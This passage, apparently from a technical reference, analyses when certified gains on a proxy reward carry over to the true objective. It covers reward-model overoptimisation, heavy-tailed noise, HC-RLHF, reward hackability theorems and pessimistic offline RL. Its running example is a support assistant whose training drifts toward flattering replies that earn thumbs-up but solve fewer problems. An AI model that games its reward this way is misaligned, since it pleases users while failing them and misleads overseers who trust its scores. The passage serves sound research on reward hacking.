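where the factors in $t$ and $p$ keep the total over all rounds from exceeding $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and eight candidates, the allowance is about 0.0016 in the first round and about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ in round 100 after three adoptions. That sounds prohibitive, but the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect grows only with the square root of the logarithm of one over the allowance, so it ends up a little more than twice as large.

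REUSE adopted no false improvement in any of the 30 runs. It also adopted far fewer changes than the simple loop, about 3 per run against 13, yet finished with nearly the same real gain, 7.02 percentage points against 7.04. The similar gains mean that the simple loop's false adoptions did little lasting damage in this experiment. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) reuses test data to get tighter bounds, and reports that the added error can be negligible next to the error from wrongly assuming an unchanging environment. Careful reuse of data is therefore a solvable problem, but all of these remedies only make a measured score a good guide to future scores of the same kind. If the score is a proxy, they give a better estimate of the proxy.

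### Noise inside the reward

Suppose one version of the assistant happens to end its replies with a cheerful sign-off, and customers click thumbs-up slightly more often because of it, whether or not the reply helped. To the company, the extra clicks are noise, since they have nothing to do with solving problems. But next month's customers will like the sign-off too, so the extra clicks will also appear in a fresh test set.

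Suppose there are 100 candidate policies. Each has a true value $V$ and a reward noise $X$, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and its proxy score is $U = V + X$. The baseline has $V = X = 0$. The best of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average, and $U$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the best proxy score is about 3.55 on average. Value and noise enter the sum in the same way, so each contributes half of this on average, and the winner's true value is about 1.77.

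A certificate would confirm the 3.55. The policy really does have that proxy score, and a million fresh test cases would show it again. Estimation noise can be added as a further layer, with a standard deviation of 1 as well:

| | Winner's score in the data used to choose it | Its score on fresh data | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy scores known exactly | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| Proxy scores estimated with error | 4.34 | 2.90 | 1.45 |

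In the second row, the safety test removes the drop from 4.34 to 2.90, which is the optimiser's curse, but it cannot detect the further drop to 1.45.

For normal distributions in general, the expected true value is a fixed fraction of the proxy score:

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u$$

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate this fraction to how often a learned reward ranks two answers correctly. A proxy as noisy as the one in the example would still rank three out of four pairs correctly. Proxy scores alone aren't enough to calculate the fraction, because they give the total variance of 2 but not how much of it is noise. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction has the same limitation, because it requires knowing how noisy the scores are.

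Still, the true gain in this example is positive, because a candidate with a higher true value needs less luck to reach a given proxy score. When the noise is independent of the true value, the candidates that score highest are therefore, on average, at least as good as the rest. A particular winner can still be worse than the baseline, but with 100 candidates and normal noise this happens only about once in 100 searches. So if a company had good reason to believe that its reward noise was independent and normal, a certified proxy gain would be decent evidence of a true gain, though a smaller one.

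*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a way to check that belief. If the true reward is normally distributed, and the noise is independent and either normal or confined to a narrow range, the paper's model implies that the true reward must keep rising as the proxy rises. In its experiments, the true reward did not always rise with the proxy, so either the noise broke these assumptions or another type of Goodhart failure was at work.

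### When the noise has heavy tails

How much of the gain remains depends on how often the noise takes extreme values. A distribution has heavy tails if its probability of exceeding a large value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$, as with stock market returns. If the sum of two normal variables is very large, both are probably fairly large. If one of them has a heavy tail instead, the sum is probably large because that variable took an extreme value, while the other is ordinary.

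*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the noise is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of everything above a proxy threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. A large proxy gain then comes with almost no true gain. If the noise is light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without bound. In the normal example, going from 100 candidates to a million raises the winner's true value from 1.77 to about 3.44.

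Their main result concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. To keep the language model close to its starting point, they penalise the KL divergence between the new model and the original. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under the new model than under the original. They hope that a small divergence limits the harm from errors in the reward model.

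Take a proxy reward that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the baseline, a heavy tail. Replies with a reward above 1,000 then occur once in a billion. A policy that sends them 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Now aim for replies with a reward above a million. Sending those once in 100,000 replies also gains at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. With a normally distributed reward of standard deviation 1, the same gain of 10 would cost a divergence of 50.

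In the heavy-tailed case, for any target proxy return, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the true reward has light tails, the true return of such a policy approaches a value no higher than the baseline's as the budget shrinks, because its behaviour is almost unchanged.

A safe policy improvement method would probably reject the most extreme of these policies, but only because it lacks data on them. A log of the baseline's behaviour won't contain a reply with a probability of $10^{-18}$, so reweighting the log would show no gain and the method would keep the baseline. The proofs for these methods also assume bounded returns. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but that bounding can distort a reward, because a trading program with clipped profits has no incentive to avoid huge losses.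 A bounded reward can also be wrong within its bounds, as when the thumbs-up rate, which never exceeds 1, is off by 0.7 for the flattering reply.

Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot, and most of the score distributions looked close to normal. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a small gain for a KL divergence of about 13. They couldn't search every sequence, and a better search might find some with higher scores.

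Light tails are not enough by themselves, because the reassuring theorems also assume that the noise is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true value is standard normal, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for options with true values between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true value, and its errors have light tails. Yet nearly all of the highest scores belong to options in that middle range, and the average true value of the top scorers tends to zero. They think such dependence is probably also why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found true reward falling.

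### A certified language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the safety test to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses human judgements to fit a reward model for how helpful an answer is and a cost model for how harmful it is. The certificate guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average cost of the returned model's answers is at most a chosen threshold $\tau$.

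Training maximises helpfulness subject to a deliberately pessimistic version of that limit:

$$\text{average cost} + K(\delta) \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \;\le\; \tau$$

The factor $K(\delta)$ shrinks as the batches and the test set grow. Chittepu and colleagues also inflate it, because training in effect compares many models on the same data and is therefore subject to the optimiser's curse. The inflation makes the candidate more likely to pass the test, but the proof relies only on the test. In the test, the trained model answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can go back to the original model.

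The HC-RLHF experiments used three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, and compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier one that has the cost limit but no test. On all three models, the cost model classed fewer of HC-RLHF's answers as harmful. With LLaMA3.2-3B, GPT-4o mini, judging harmlessness on 100 prompts, preferred HC-RLHF in 46% of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 29%. With Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 49% and 33%. HC-RLHF also did better on helpfulness.

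In 30 runs on the smallest model with $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the real failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable support for the guarantee. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe one. In single runs at five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

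Those checks and the theorem all use the learned cost model to decide what counts as unsafe. The theorem defines safety as the cost model's average score, so the held-out answers are unbiased evidence about safety by definition. More data would not expose a type of harmful answer that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. Training also pushes towards such answers, because they are an easy way to be helpful without a high cost score. A stricter $\tau$ leaves some room for these errors, but the theorem gives no way to tell how much is enough.

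Even the meaning of zero cost is uncertain. The cost model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people marked as more harmful, and its training objective depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the human judgements equally well, but could make a model that had passed the safety test fail it. Safe RLHF helps to set the zero point with extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

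They do discuss limits to the guarantee. The t-test again relies on normality, and they offer a bound that does not, for costs within a known range. They also assume that the prompts in use resemble those in training, and warn that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. In an appendix, they mention that optimising the learned helpfulness reward too hard can raise its score while the answers get worse, but the theorem has no term for error in the cost model.

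The framework behind HC-RLHF is more explicit about this. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) let users supply their own measure of undesirable behaviour, then limit the probability that an algorithm makes it worse. They say the framework does not address giving machines human-like values, or avoiding harms "that the user never considered". In their diabetes simulation, the measure was how often a patient's blood sugar fell dangerously low, which can be measured directly in a simulator. HC-RLHF has to learn its measure from people's comparisons, so its definition of safe includes any errors in that learning.

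## Can a certified gain on the proxy be a loss on the true objective?

A certified gain on the proxy can be a loss on the true objective, and a line of algebra gives the size of the loss. The true reward of a state-action pair is its proxy reward minus its proxy error. A return is a weighted average of rewards, so a policy's true return is likewise its proxy return minus its average proxy error. Subtracting the baseline's figures from the new policy's gives the gain identity:

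$$\underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{new}}, R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}_{\text{true gain}} = \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{new}}, \tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}_{\text{proxy gain}} - \underbrace{\big(J(\pi_{\text{new}}, \tilde R - R) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R - R)\big)}_{\text{change in average proxy error}}$$

A certificate puts a lower limit on the proxy gain. It puts no limit on the last term, which depends on the true reward.

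If the support assistant always sent the thorough reply, its thumbs-up rate would rise by 0.112 and its average proxy error would fall from 0.014 to 0, so the true gain would be 0.126. If it always flattered, its thumbs-up rate would rise by 0.312, but its average proxy error would rise from 0.014 to 0.7, so the true gain would be 0.312 − 0.686 = −0.374. Only the change in the error matters, so a proxy that over-rated every reply by the same amount would still give the correct gain.

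### A proxy that is accurate everywhere

The simplest way to control the last term is to assume that the proxy error is never larger than some $\varepsilon$, in either direction, for any state-action pair. Every policy's average error then lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and switching policies can change it by at most $2\varepsilon$:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{proxy gain} - 2\varepsilon$$

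In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove the same bound for language models. They fine-tune a model on example answers, and their proxy rewards each token (a word or piece of a word) by how much more likely it is under the finished model than under a half-trained version. They add up the rewards of an answer instead of averaging them, so for answers of $H$ tokens the possible shortfall is $2H\varepsilon$. They conclude that raising the proxy return safely improves the true objective once the proxy is accurate enough. The longer the answers, the more accurate the proxy has to be. With 1,024 tokens, the limit in their fine-tuning set-up, a proxy gain of 10 is sure to carry over only if the error is below about 0.005 at every token, which nobody can check without knowing the true reward.

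In the support example, the flattering reply makes $\varepsilon$ 0.7, so the possible shortfall is 1.4, which makes the bound uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting 0.35 from every thumbs-up rate tightens the bound without changing any comparison between policies. The errors then run from −0.35 to 0.35, and the possible shortfall falls to 0.7. For the policy that always flatters, the bound now guarantees only a gain of at least 0.312 − 0.7 = −0.388, close to the actual −0.374. To rule out a loss for this policy, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.156 or less.

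The forum post *Bounding Goodhart's Law* points out that the argument only needs the proxy, on average, not to over-rate the new policy's behaviour by much or under-rate the baseline's by much. The proxy's errors on replies that neither policy sends don't matter, so there is no need to limit every error. The post therefore recommends setting the proxy too low when information is missing. It also sketches a training loop, which it calls very flawed and offers only as an illustration. The loop fits a reward to behaviour that people have scored, trains a policy on it, then lowers the reward of whatever that policy does, as long as the scored human behaviour doesn't end up under-rated.

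A commenter on the post doubts that anyone will have a bound on every error. They think it is more realistic to hope for a low average error over some ordinary set of plans, with huge errors in a few cases, such as when a system fools the proxy entirely. A policy that maximises the proxy may well choose those cases.

### Proxies that never rank policies the wrong way round

Accuracy may not be necessary if the proxy at least puts policies in the right order. Skalse and colleagues ask when this happens. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

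$$J(\pi, \tilde R) < J(\pi', \tilde R) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi, R) > J(\pi', R)$$

A proxy and a true reward form an unhackable pair if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still rank two policies as equal when one is better under the true reward.

Their theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It considers all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, and it includes policies that choose at random. Over this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if at least one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same return. Two reward functions are equivalent if they put all policies in the same order. (The paper's abstract mentions only the case of a constant reward, but the theorem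 allows both exceptions.)

The support example shows how a gain on the proxy can be a loss on the true objective. Let $t$ be the share of thorough replies and $f$ the share of flattering ones, with ordinary replies making up the rest. The proxy return is $0.5 + 0.2t + 0.4f$ and the true return is $0.5 + 0.2t - 0.3f$. On a graph of $t$ against $f$, the policies with the same proxy return as the baseline lie on a straight line, and so do the policies with the same true return as the baseline. The two lines cross at the baseline with different slopes, so there is a wedge between them where policies have a higher proxy return and a lower true return. Moving one percentage point of traffic from ordinary to flattering replies puts the policy in this wedge, raising the proxy return by 0.004 and lowering the true return by 0.003. The wedge disappears only if the two lines coincide. Skalse and colleagues'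 proof uses the same argument in more dimensions, with occupancy measures in place of points on the graph.

Shrinking the set of policies doesn't remove the wedge as long as the set still contains a small solid region, because the wedge extends to the point where the lines cross. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when restricted to policies within a fixed margin of the best return, or to nearly deterministic policies.

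For any finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently, however, and for any true reward, they prove that some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. Suppose the company will only ever send one kind of reply, and its proxy scores ordinary replies 0.5, thorough ones 0.7 and flattering ones 0.5. This proxy wrongly scores ordinary and flattering replies equally, but it never ranks a worse reply above a better one. The proxy stops being safe once the assistant may mix replies. Sending 90% flattering and 10% thorough replies scores 0.52, which beats always sending ordinary ones, although it solves only 25% of problems instead of 50%. The main methods for safe policy improvement do return mixed policies, so this exception is of limited use to them.

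Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, arguably too strict. One misordered pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever reach them. The definition also counts cases where the proxy undervalues an excellent but complicated policy, which is a smaller worry than rewarding a bad one. Optimising a hackable proxy won't necessarily cause harm.

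Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true return in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. They drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell. This figure comes from random rewards, not designed ones, and it counts falls from the highest true return reached along the way, so the final policy may still be better than the starting one.

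### Comparing with one fixed baseline

A certificate involves fewer comparisons than Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it always compares the new policy with the same baseline. A certified gain on the proxy cannot be a loss on the true objective if every policy whose proxy return is at least the baseline's also has a true return at least the baseline's. The derivation below shows exactly which proxies have this property. It is this reference's own, but it builds on published work on inferring rewards from behaviour.

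The property holds if and only if the true reward can be written as

$$R(s,a) = \lambda\,\tilde R(s,a) \;+\; \Big(\eta(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\eta(s')\Big) \;+\; b(s,a)$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The multiple $\lambda$ must not be negative, and $\eta$ can be any number for each state. The bonus $b$ must not be negative either, and it must be zero for every state-action pair that the baseline visits.

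The term in large brackets adds the same amount to every policy's return. After discounting, a policy loses whatever it gains from $\eta$ in one state when it moves to the next, so the total depends only on where histories start. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such terms, known as potential shaping. The support assistant gives one reply per conversation, so for it the term is a constant.

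To prove the claim, let $d(s,a)$ be the new policy's occupancy measure minus the baseline's. These differences have to obey two kinds of rule. The time a policy spends in a state must match the time it spends on transitions into that state, so for every state $s$

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,d(s',a')$$

The other rule is that $d(s,a)$ can't be negative where the baseline's share is already zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour restate the known result that these flow equations, with non-negative shares, describe the possible occupancy measures exactly. It follows that any $d$ that obeys both rules, once shrunk far enough, is the difference between the baseline and some real policy. Shrinking $d$ does not change the sign of either gain. The property therefore holds if, for every $d$ that obeys the rules,

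$$\sum_{s,a} \tilde R(s,a)\,d(s,a) \ge 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,d(s,a) \ge 0$$

and it fails otherwise.

Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, gives the condition for this to be true. In the form needed here, an inequality of this kind follows from a finite list of inequalities and equations exactly when it is a sum of non-negative multiples of the inequalities and any multiples of the equations. The multiplier $\lambda$ applies to the proxy inequality, $\eta(s)$ to the flow equation of state $s$, and $b(s,a)$ to the inequality for each pair that the baseline never visits. Collecting the coefficients of $d(s,a)$ gives the formula.

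Moving $R$ to the other side of the same condition shows that the baseline must be optimal for the reward $\lambda \tilde R - R$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, without safety constraints or regularisation, the rewards for which a given policy is optimal are the shaping terms plus penalties on state-action pairs that the policy never visits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same set geometrically, as a cone of directions pointing outward from the set of occupancy measures. When $\lambda$ is 1, $\lambda \tilde R - R$ is the proxy error in the gain identity. The baseline must then already have the highest average proxy error of any policy, so switching to another policy cannot increase it.

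On state-action pairs that the baseline never visits, the condition allows the proxy to be too low by any amount, but not too high. On pairs that the baseline does visit, the proxy can differ from the true reward only by a change of scale and shaping. Laidlaw and colleagues note that improving on the baseline in both rewards may require using a pair that it never visits, and a proxy that under-rates this pair may steer the search away from it.

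If the baseline visits every state-action pair, $b$ is zero everywhere. The true reward must then be equivalent to the proxy or trivial, so the restriction in Skalse and colleagues' theorem still applies when the baseline is fixed. Fixing the baseline also removes one of the theorem's exceptions. They count a constant proxy as unhackable because all policies score the same on it, but this means that policies worse than the baseline on the true reward still match it on the proxy.

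The support assistant's baseline sends ordinary, thorough and flattering replies. The solve rates for ordinary and thorough replies force $\lambda = 1$ and a shaping constant of 0, so the condition requires flattering replies to solve exactly 90% of problems, but they solve 20%. If the baseline never sent flattering replies, any rate of 90% or more would satisfy the condition, and 20% would still fail. The proof also implies that when the condition fails, harmful policies exist arbitrarily close to the baseline. Keeping changes small therefore limits the size of any loss but does not rule one out.

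### When more data makes the outcome worse

When the log is small, a method for safe policy improvement may avoid the flattering reply only because the log contains too few examples of it. Suppose the company runs SPIBB with a threshold of 50, so that any reply appearing fewer than 50 times in the log keeps its baseline probability. The table compares typical logs of two sizes.

| | 1,000 logged conversations | 10,000 logged conversations |
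|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies in the log | about 20 | about 200 |
| Policy that SPIBB returns | 98% thorough, 2% flattering | 100% flattering |
| Proxy return (baseline 0.588) | 0.704 | 0.900 |
| Proxy gain | 0.116 | 0.312 |
| Change in average proxy error | 0 | 0.686 |
| True return (baseline 0.574) | 0.690 | 0.200 |
| True gain | 0.116 | −0.374 |

With 1,000 logged conversations, the share of flattering replies doesn't change, so the average proxy error stays the same and the whole proxy gain is a true gain. With 10,000, the log has enough flattering replies to pass the threshold. They have the highest thumbs-up rate, so the method sends only those, and the rate of problems solved falls from 0.574 to 0.200. The switch happens at around 2,500 conversations, when the log has about 50 flattering replies.

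A safety test on held-out data would not catch this if the test set were large enough. Under importance weighting, each flattering reply in the baseline's log has a weight of 50 and every other reply a weight of 0, so the estimate of 0.9 depends on few conversations and is noisy. With 1,000 test conversations, its standard error is about 0.21 and the 95% lower bound from the t-test is about 0.55. This is below the baseline's 0.588, so the test rejects the always-flattering policy. The policy starts to pass at about 1,230 conversations. With 10,000, the standard error is about 0.066 and the lower bound is about 0.79, so the test accepts the policy and certifies a proxy gain of at least 0.20. The actual proxy gain is 0.312.

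SPIBB's own theorem needs more data to certify anything. At a threshold of 50, its tolerance $\zeta$ is about 1.56, so it guarantees no improvement. A threshold of about 1,800 would reduce $\zeta$ to zero for the always-flattering policy, and the log would reach that threshold at around 90,000 conversations. Until then, SPIBB limits the flattering reply to 2% because the thumbs-up rate is uncertain. A stricter threshold therefore only delays the failure, since more data resolves that uncertainty but leaves the proxy error at 0.7.

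Proxy errors on rare outputs have less effect under some learning methods. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient, which improves a policy by many small steps, for models that turn numerical scores into probabilities, as language models do. It proves that if the proxy is wrong only on outputs that are improbable under the starting policy, policies trained on the proxy and on the true reward stay close together. Each step changes an output's score in proportion to how often the policy already produces it, so an error on a rare output has little influence. SPIBB instead solves the estimated model outright, so the flattering reply can go from 2% of the traffic to all of it in one update. How much protection rarity gives therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the data, and the certificates do not account for this.

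### Low average error on the training data

Comparing the proxy with the true reward on a sample of the baseline's conversations is not enough to show that the proxy is safe to optimise. In the support example, the average proxy error in such a sample is only 0.014, yet the policy that maximises the proxy is the worst one available. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen in general. A learned reward model can have low expected error on its training distribution, yet optimising it can produce a policy with high regret, meaning a true return far below the best achievable. This happens because optimisation shifts the distribution, leading the policy to behave in ways that were rare in the training data.

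Experiments support this. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward functions learned from stated preferences. A model was more likely to learn the wrong reward when the preferences were noisy, when irrelevant features correlated with the preferred behaviour, or when it could not observe all the relevant information. Optimising such a reward took the policy outside the reward's training distribution, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward low.

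Fluri and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but the threshold depends on the training distribution. In the support example, the rarest reply makes up 2% of the baseline's traffic. If the average size of the error over that traffic is $D$, no single reply can have an error larger than $D/0.02$. The uniform bound then rules out a loss at a proxy gain of 0.312 only if $D$ is about 0.003 or less.

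The requirement becomes stricter as flattering replies become rarer. If the baseline flattered one customer in 10,000, the average proxy error would be 0.00007, small enough to pass almost any audit. A log of a million conversations would still contain about 100 flattering replies, enough for SPIBB with a threshold of 50 to choose a policy that sends only flattering replies. That policy would solve 20% of problems, while the best policy would solve 70%.

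## Does staying within the baseline's data protect against a wrong reward?

In the support example, the learned policy could switch to flattering replies only because the baseline sometimes sent them, so a large enough log held many examples. Suppose instead that the baseline sends 60% ordinary replies, 40% thorough ones and no flattering ones. Its thumbs-up rate and its rate of solved problems are both 0.58. A method that sends only replies found in the log would switch to thorough replies and score 0.7 on both measures. A program that learned by trying out replies on customers would find that flattery gets a 0.9 thumbs-up rate, switch to it, and solve 20% of problems.

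The mechanism behind the certificate, rather than the certificate itself, prevents this loss by keeping the new policy where data exist and so away from the region where an extremal failure happens. SPIBB and conformal policy control enforce this limit exactly, because neither can take an action that the baseline never takes. Most other algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from a fixed log without further trials, rely on pessimism, assigning low value to state-action pairs with little or no data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover well, but that guarantee also applies only to the logged reward.

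### Training on rewards that are plainly wrong

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well the data alone protect against a wrong reward. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the negated true reward, then measured the resulting policies on the true reward. They ran five algorithms: ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; IQL and CQL, which are popular in practice; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from past data without explicitly maximising a return. For comparison they used behaviour cloning, which copies the actions in the data and ignores rewards.

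Fifteen of the datasets come from D4RL, a benchmark in which simulated robots have to run forward. The one-legged hopper and two-legged walker2d can fall over, which ends the episode, while halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps. A "medium" dataset comes from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" from many policies, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of half-trained and expert ones. The table gives ATAC's scores, averaged over ten runs, on a scale where a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100.

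| Dataset | Average in the data | Behaviour cloning | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, random reward | ATAC, negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d, medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
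| halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the hopper's medium dataset, ATAC did better with the negated reward than with the true one. Episodes in that dataset last 457 steps on average, but the policy trained on the negated reward stayed up for about 998 of 1,000 possible steps. The hopper's true reward includes a point for every step it stays up, so a policy that avoids falling scores well even if its training reward doesn't favour staying up.

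Staying upright isn't always enough for a high score. On the hopper's medium-replay data, PSPI with a zero reward lasted all 1,000 steps but scored only 32.4, compared with 101.4 with the true reward. It had probably learned to stay upright without moving forward much.

With the negated reward, ATAC still beat the average of the data on 13 of the 15 datasets, though by less than a point on two of them. It failed on the walker2d and halfcheetah medium-expert datasets. On the halfcheetah dataset, ATAC scored well below the data's average with all three wrong rewards, and behaviour cloning would have been the better choice.

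Among the other algorithms, the decision transformer was mostly insensitive to the reward. CQL scored 2.0 on walker2d-medium with a zero reward, down from 81.4, but the reward may not be the cause. In all the wrongly labelled hopper and walker2d datasets, Li and colleagues also removed the transitions in which the robot falls. When they removed these transitions and kept the true reward, CQL scored only 2.1. With the true reward, ATAC and PSPI mostly scored about the same whether or not the data included the falls.

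A more serious reason for caution about the good scores is that Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose the degree of pessimism. For each dataset and each type of reward, they tried up to four settings of the parameters that control pessimism and kept the one with the best true score. They then reported results from fresh runs, so the optimiser's curse doesn't inflate the scores. But someone who has only a proxy can't choose the settings this way, and might get less protection.

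In the second benchmark, Meta-World, a robot arm does tasks such as pushing an object or opening a drawer. For each of 15 tasks, the data contained 10 attempts by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added. Li and colleagues tested the policies on 50 new goals. On inserting a peg, behaviour cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated rewards. On reaching for a target, behaviour cloning succeeded 59% of the time and ATAC at least 81% with every reward.

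ATAC did less well on opening a drawer, falling from 72% with the true reward to 35% with zero rewards, while behaviour cloning got 88%. On picking objects from a bin, ATAC got 41% even with the true reward, compared with 72% for behaviour cloning, so the algorithm itself was the weak point there.

In Meta-World, data with wrong labels still contains information about the task, because successful attempts end with a signal that the goal has been reached, while failures time out after 500 steps. Li and colleagues added this signal, and they say that data from the original environment, where every attempt has the same length, would not generally show the effect.

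### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a five-by-five grid in which an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other step. An episode has 20 steps, and an agent that reaches the key stays there without penalty. The data contain 100 identical episodes in which the agent takes the best route to the key and 400 identical ones in which it touches lava, where recording stops as soon as it does.

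Behaviour cloning copies the most common behaviour, walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI reaches the key and gets the best possible return, 0.92, whether it trains on the true reward or any of the three wrong ones.

PEVI works backwards from the last step, estimating the return still to come from each state. If the data contain no action for a state at a given step, PEVI gives that state a value below the lowest return possible under the reward in use. The lava episodes stop early, so the state where they stop gets this low value, and so does the path leading there. Only the route to the key continues through all 20 steps. Under the negated reward, touching lava earns a point and reaching the key loses one, but the penalty for running out of data is larger than that difference, so PEVI still takes the route to the key.

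Even without rewards, the log reflected a judgement about lava, because someone had decided to stop recording when an episode touched it. If recording had continued to step 20, the lava route would have been as well covered as the route to the key, and PEVI with the negated reward would have chosen the lava. Li and colleagues had to remove the falls from the hopper and walker2d data for the same reason. With a terminal signal, a fall counts as a state in which the robot can remain forever, so a policy could stay within the data by falling.

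### The constrained problem behind pessimism

Their theorem makes this general. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi, \tilde R) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{(s,a)\,\notin\,\text{support}} \mu_\pi(s,a) = 0$$

even though nobody gave it the constraint. They call the resulting tendency to stay within the data over the long run a "survival instinct". The support here is that of the logged data.

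The proof uses the fact that the data cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only outside the support. A pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these reward functions at once, provided the rewards for unseen state-action pairs don't fall below some very low value. One of these functions equals the proxy inside the support and gives a large penalty for every step outside it. A policy that often left the support would do badly under that reward, so the algorithm can't return such a policy. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms have this property, but they don't prove it for IQL or CQL.

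The constraint alone doesn't make a policy good. For that, the theorem needs what Li and colleagues call positive data bias. Data are $1/\varepsilon$-positively biased for a class of rewards if, whichever of those rewards is the proxy, every policy that solves the constrained problem has a true return within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The theorem then says that with high probability

$$J(\pi^*, R) - J(\pi_{\text{new}}, R) \le \varepsilon + O(\iota)$$

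where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward, which the data must cover, and $\iota$ shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows. The probability of leaving the support is also at most about $\iota$. Li and colleagues therefore describe offline reinforcement learning as "doubly robust", since it works if either the reward is right or the data are positively biased.

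They give three conditions that produce a positive bias.

- **The proxy is accurate inside the support.** If the proxy differs from the true reward by at most $\varepsilon_1$ there, apart from potential shaping, then $\varepsilon$ is $2\varepsilon_1$ on the rescaled return. Errors outside the support can have any finite size.
- **The data come from an optimal policy.** The only way to stay within the data is then to act optimally, so any reward will do. This fits the good results on expert datasets.
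- **Longer episodes are better ones.** This happens when someone stops recording or intervenes after a serious mistake, as with the lava.

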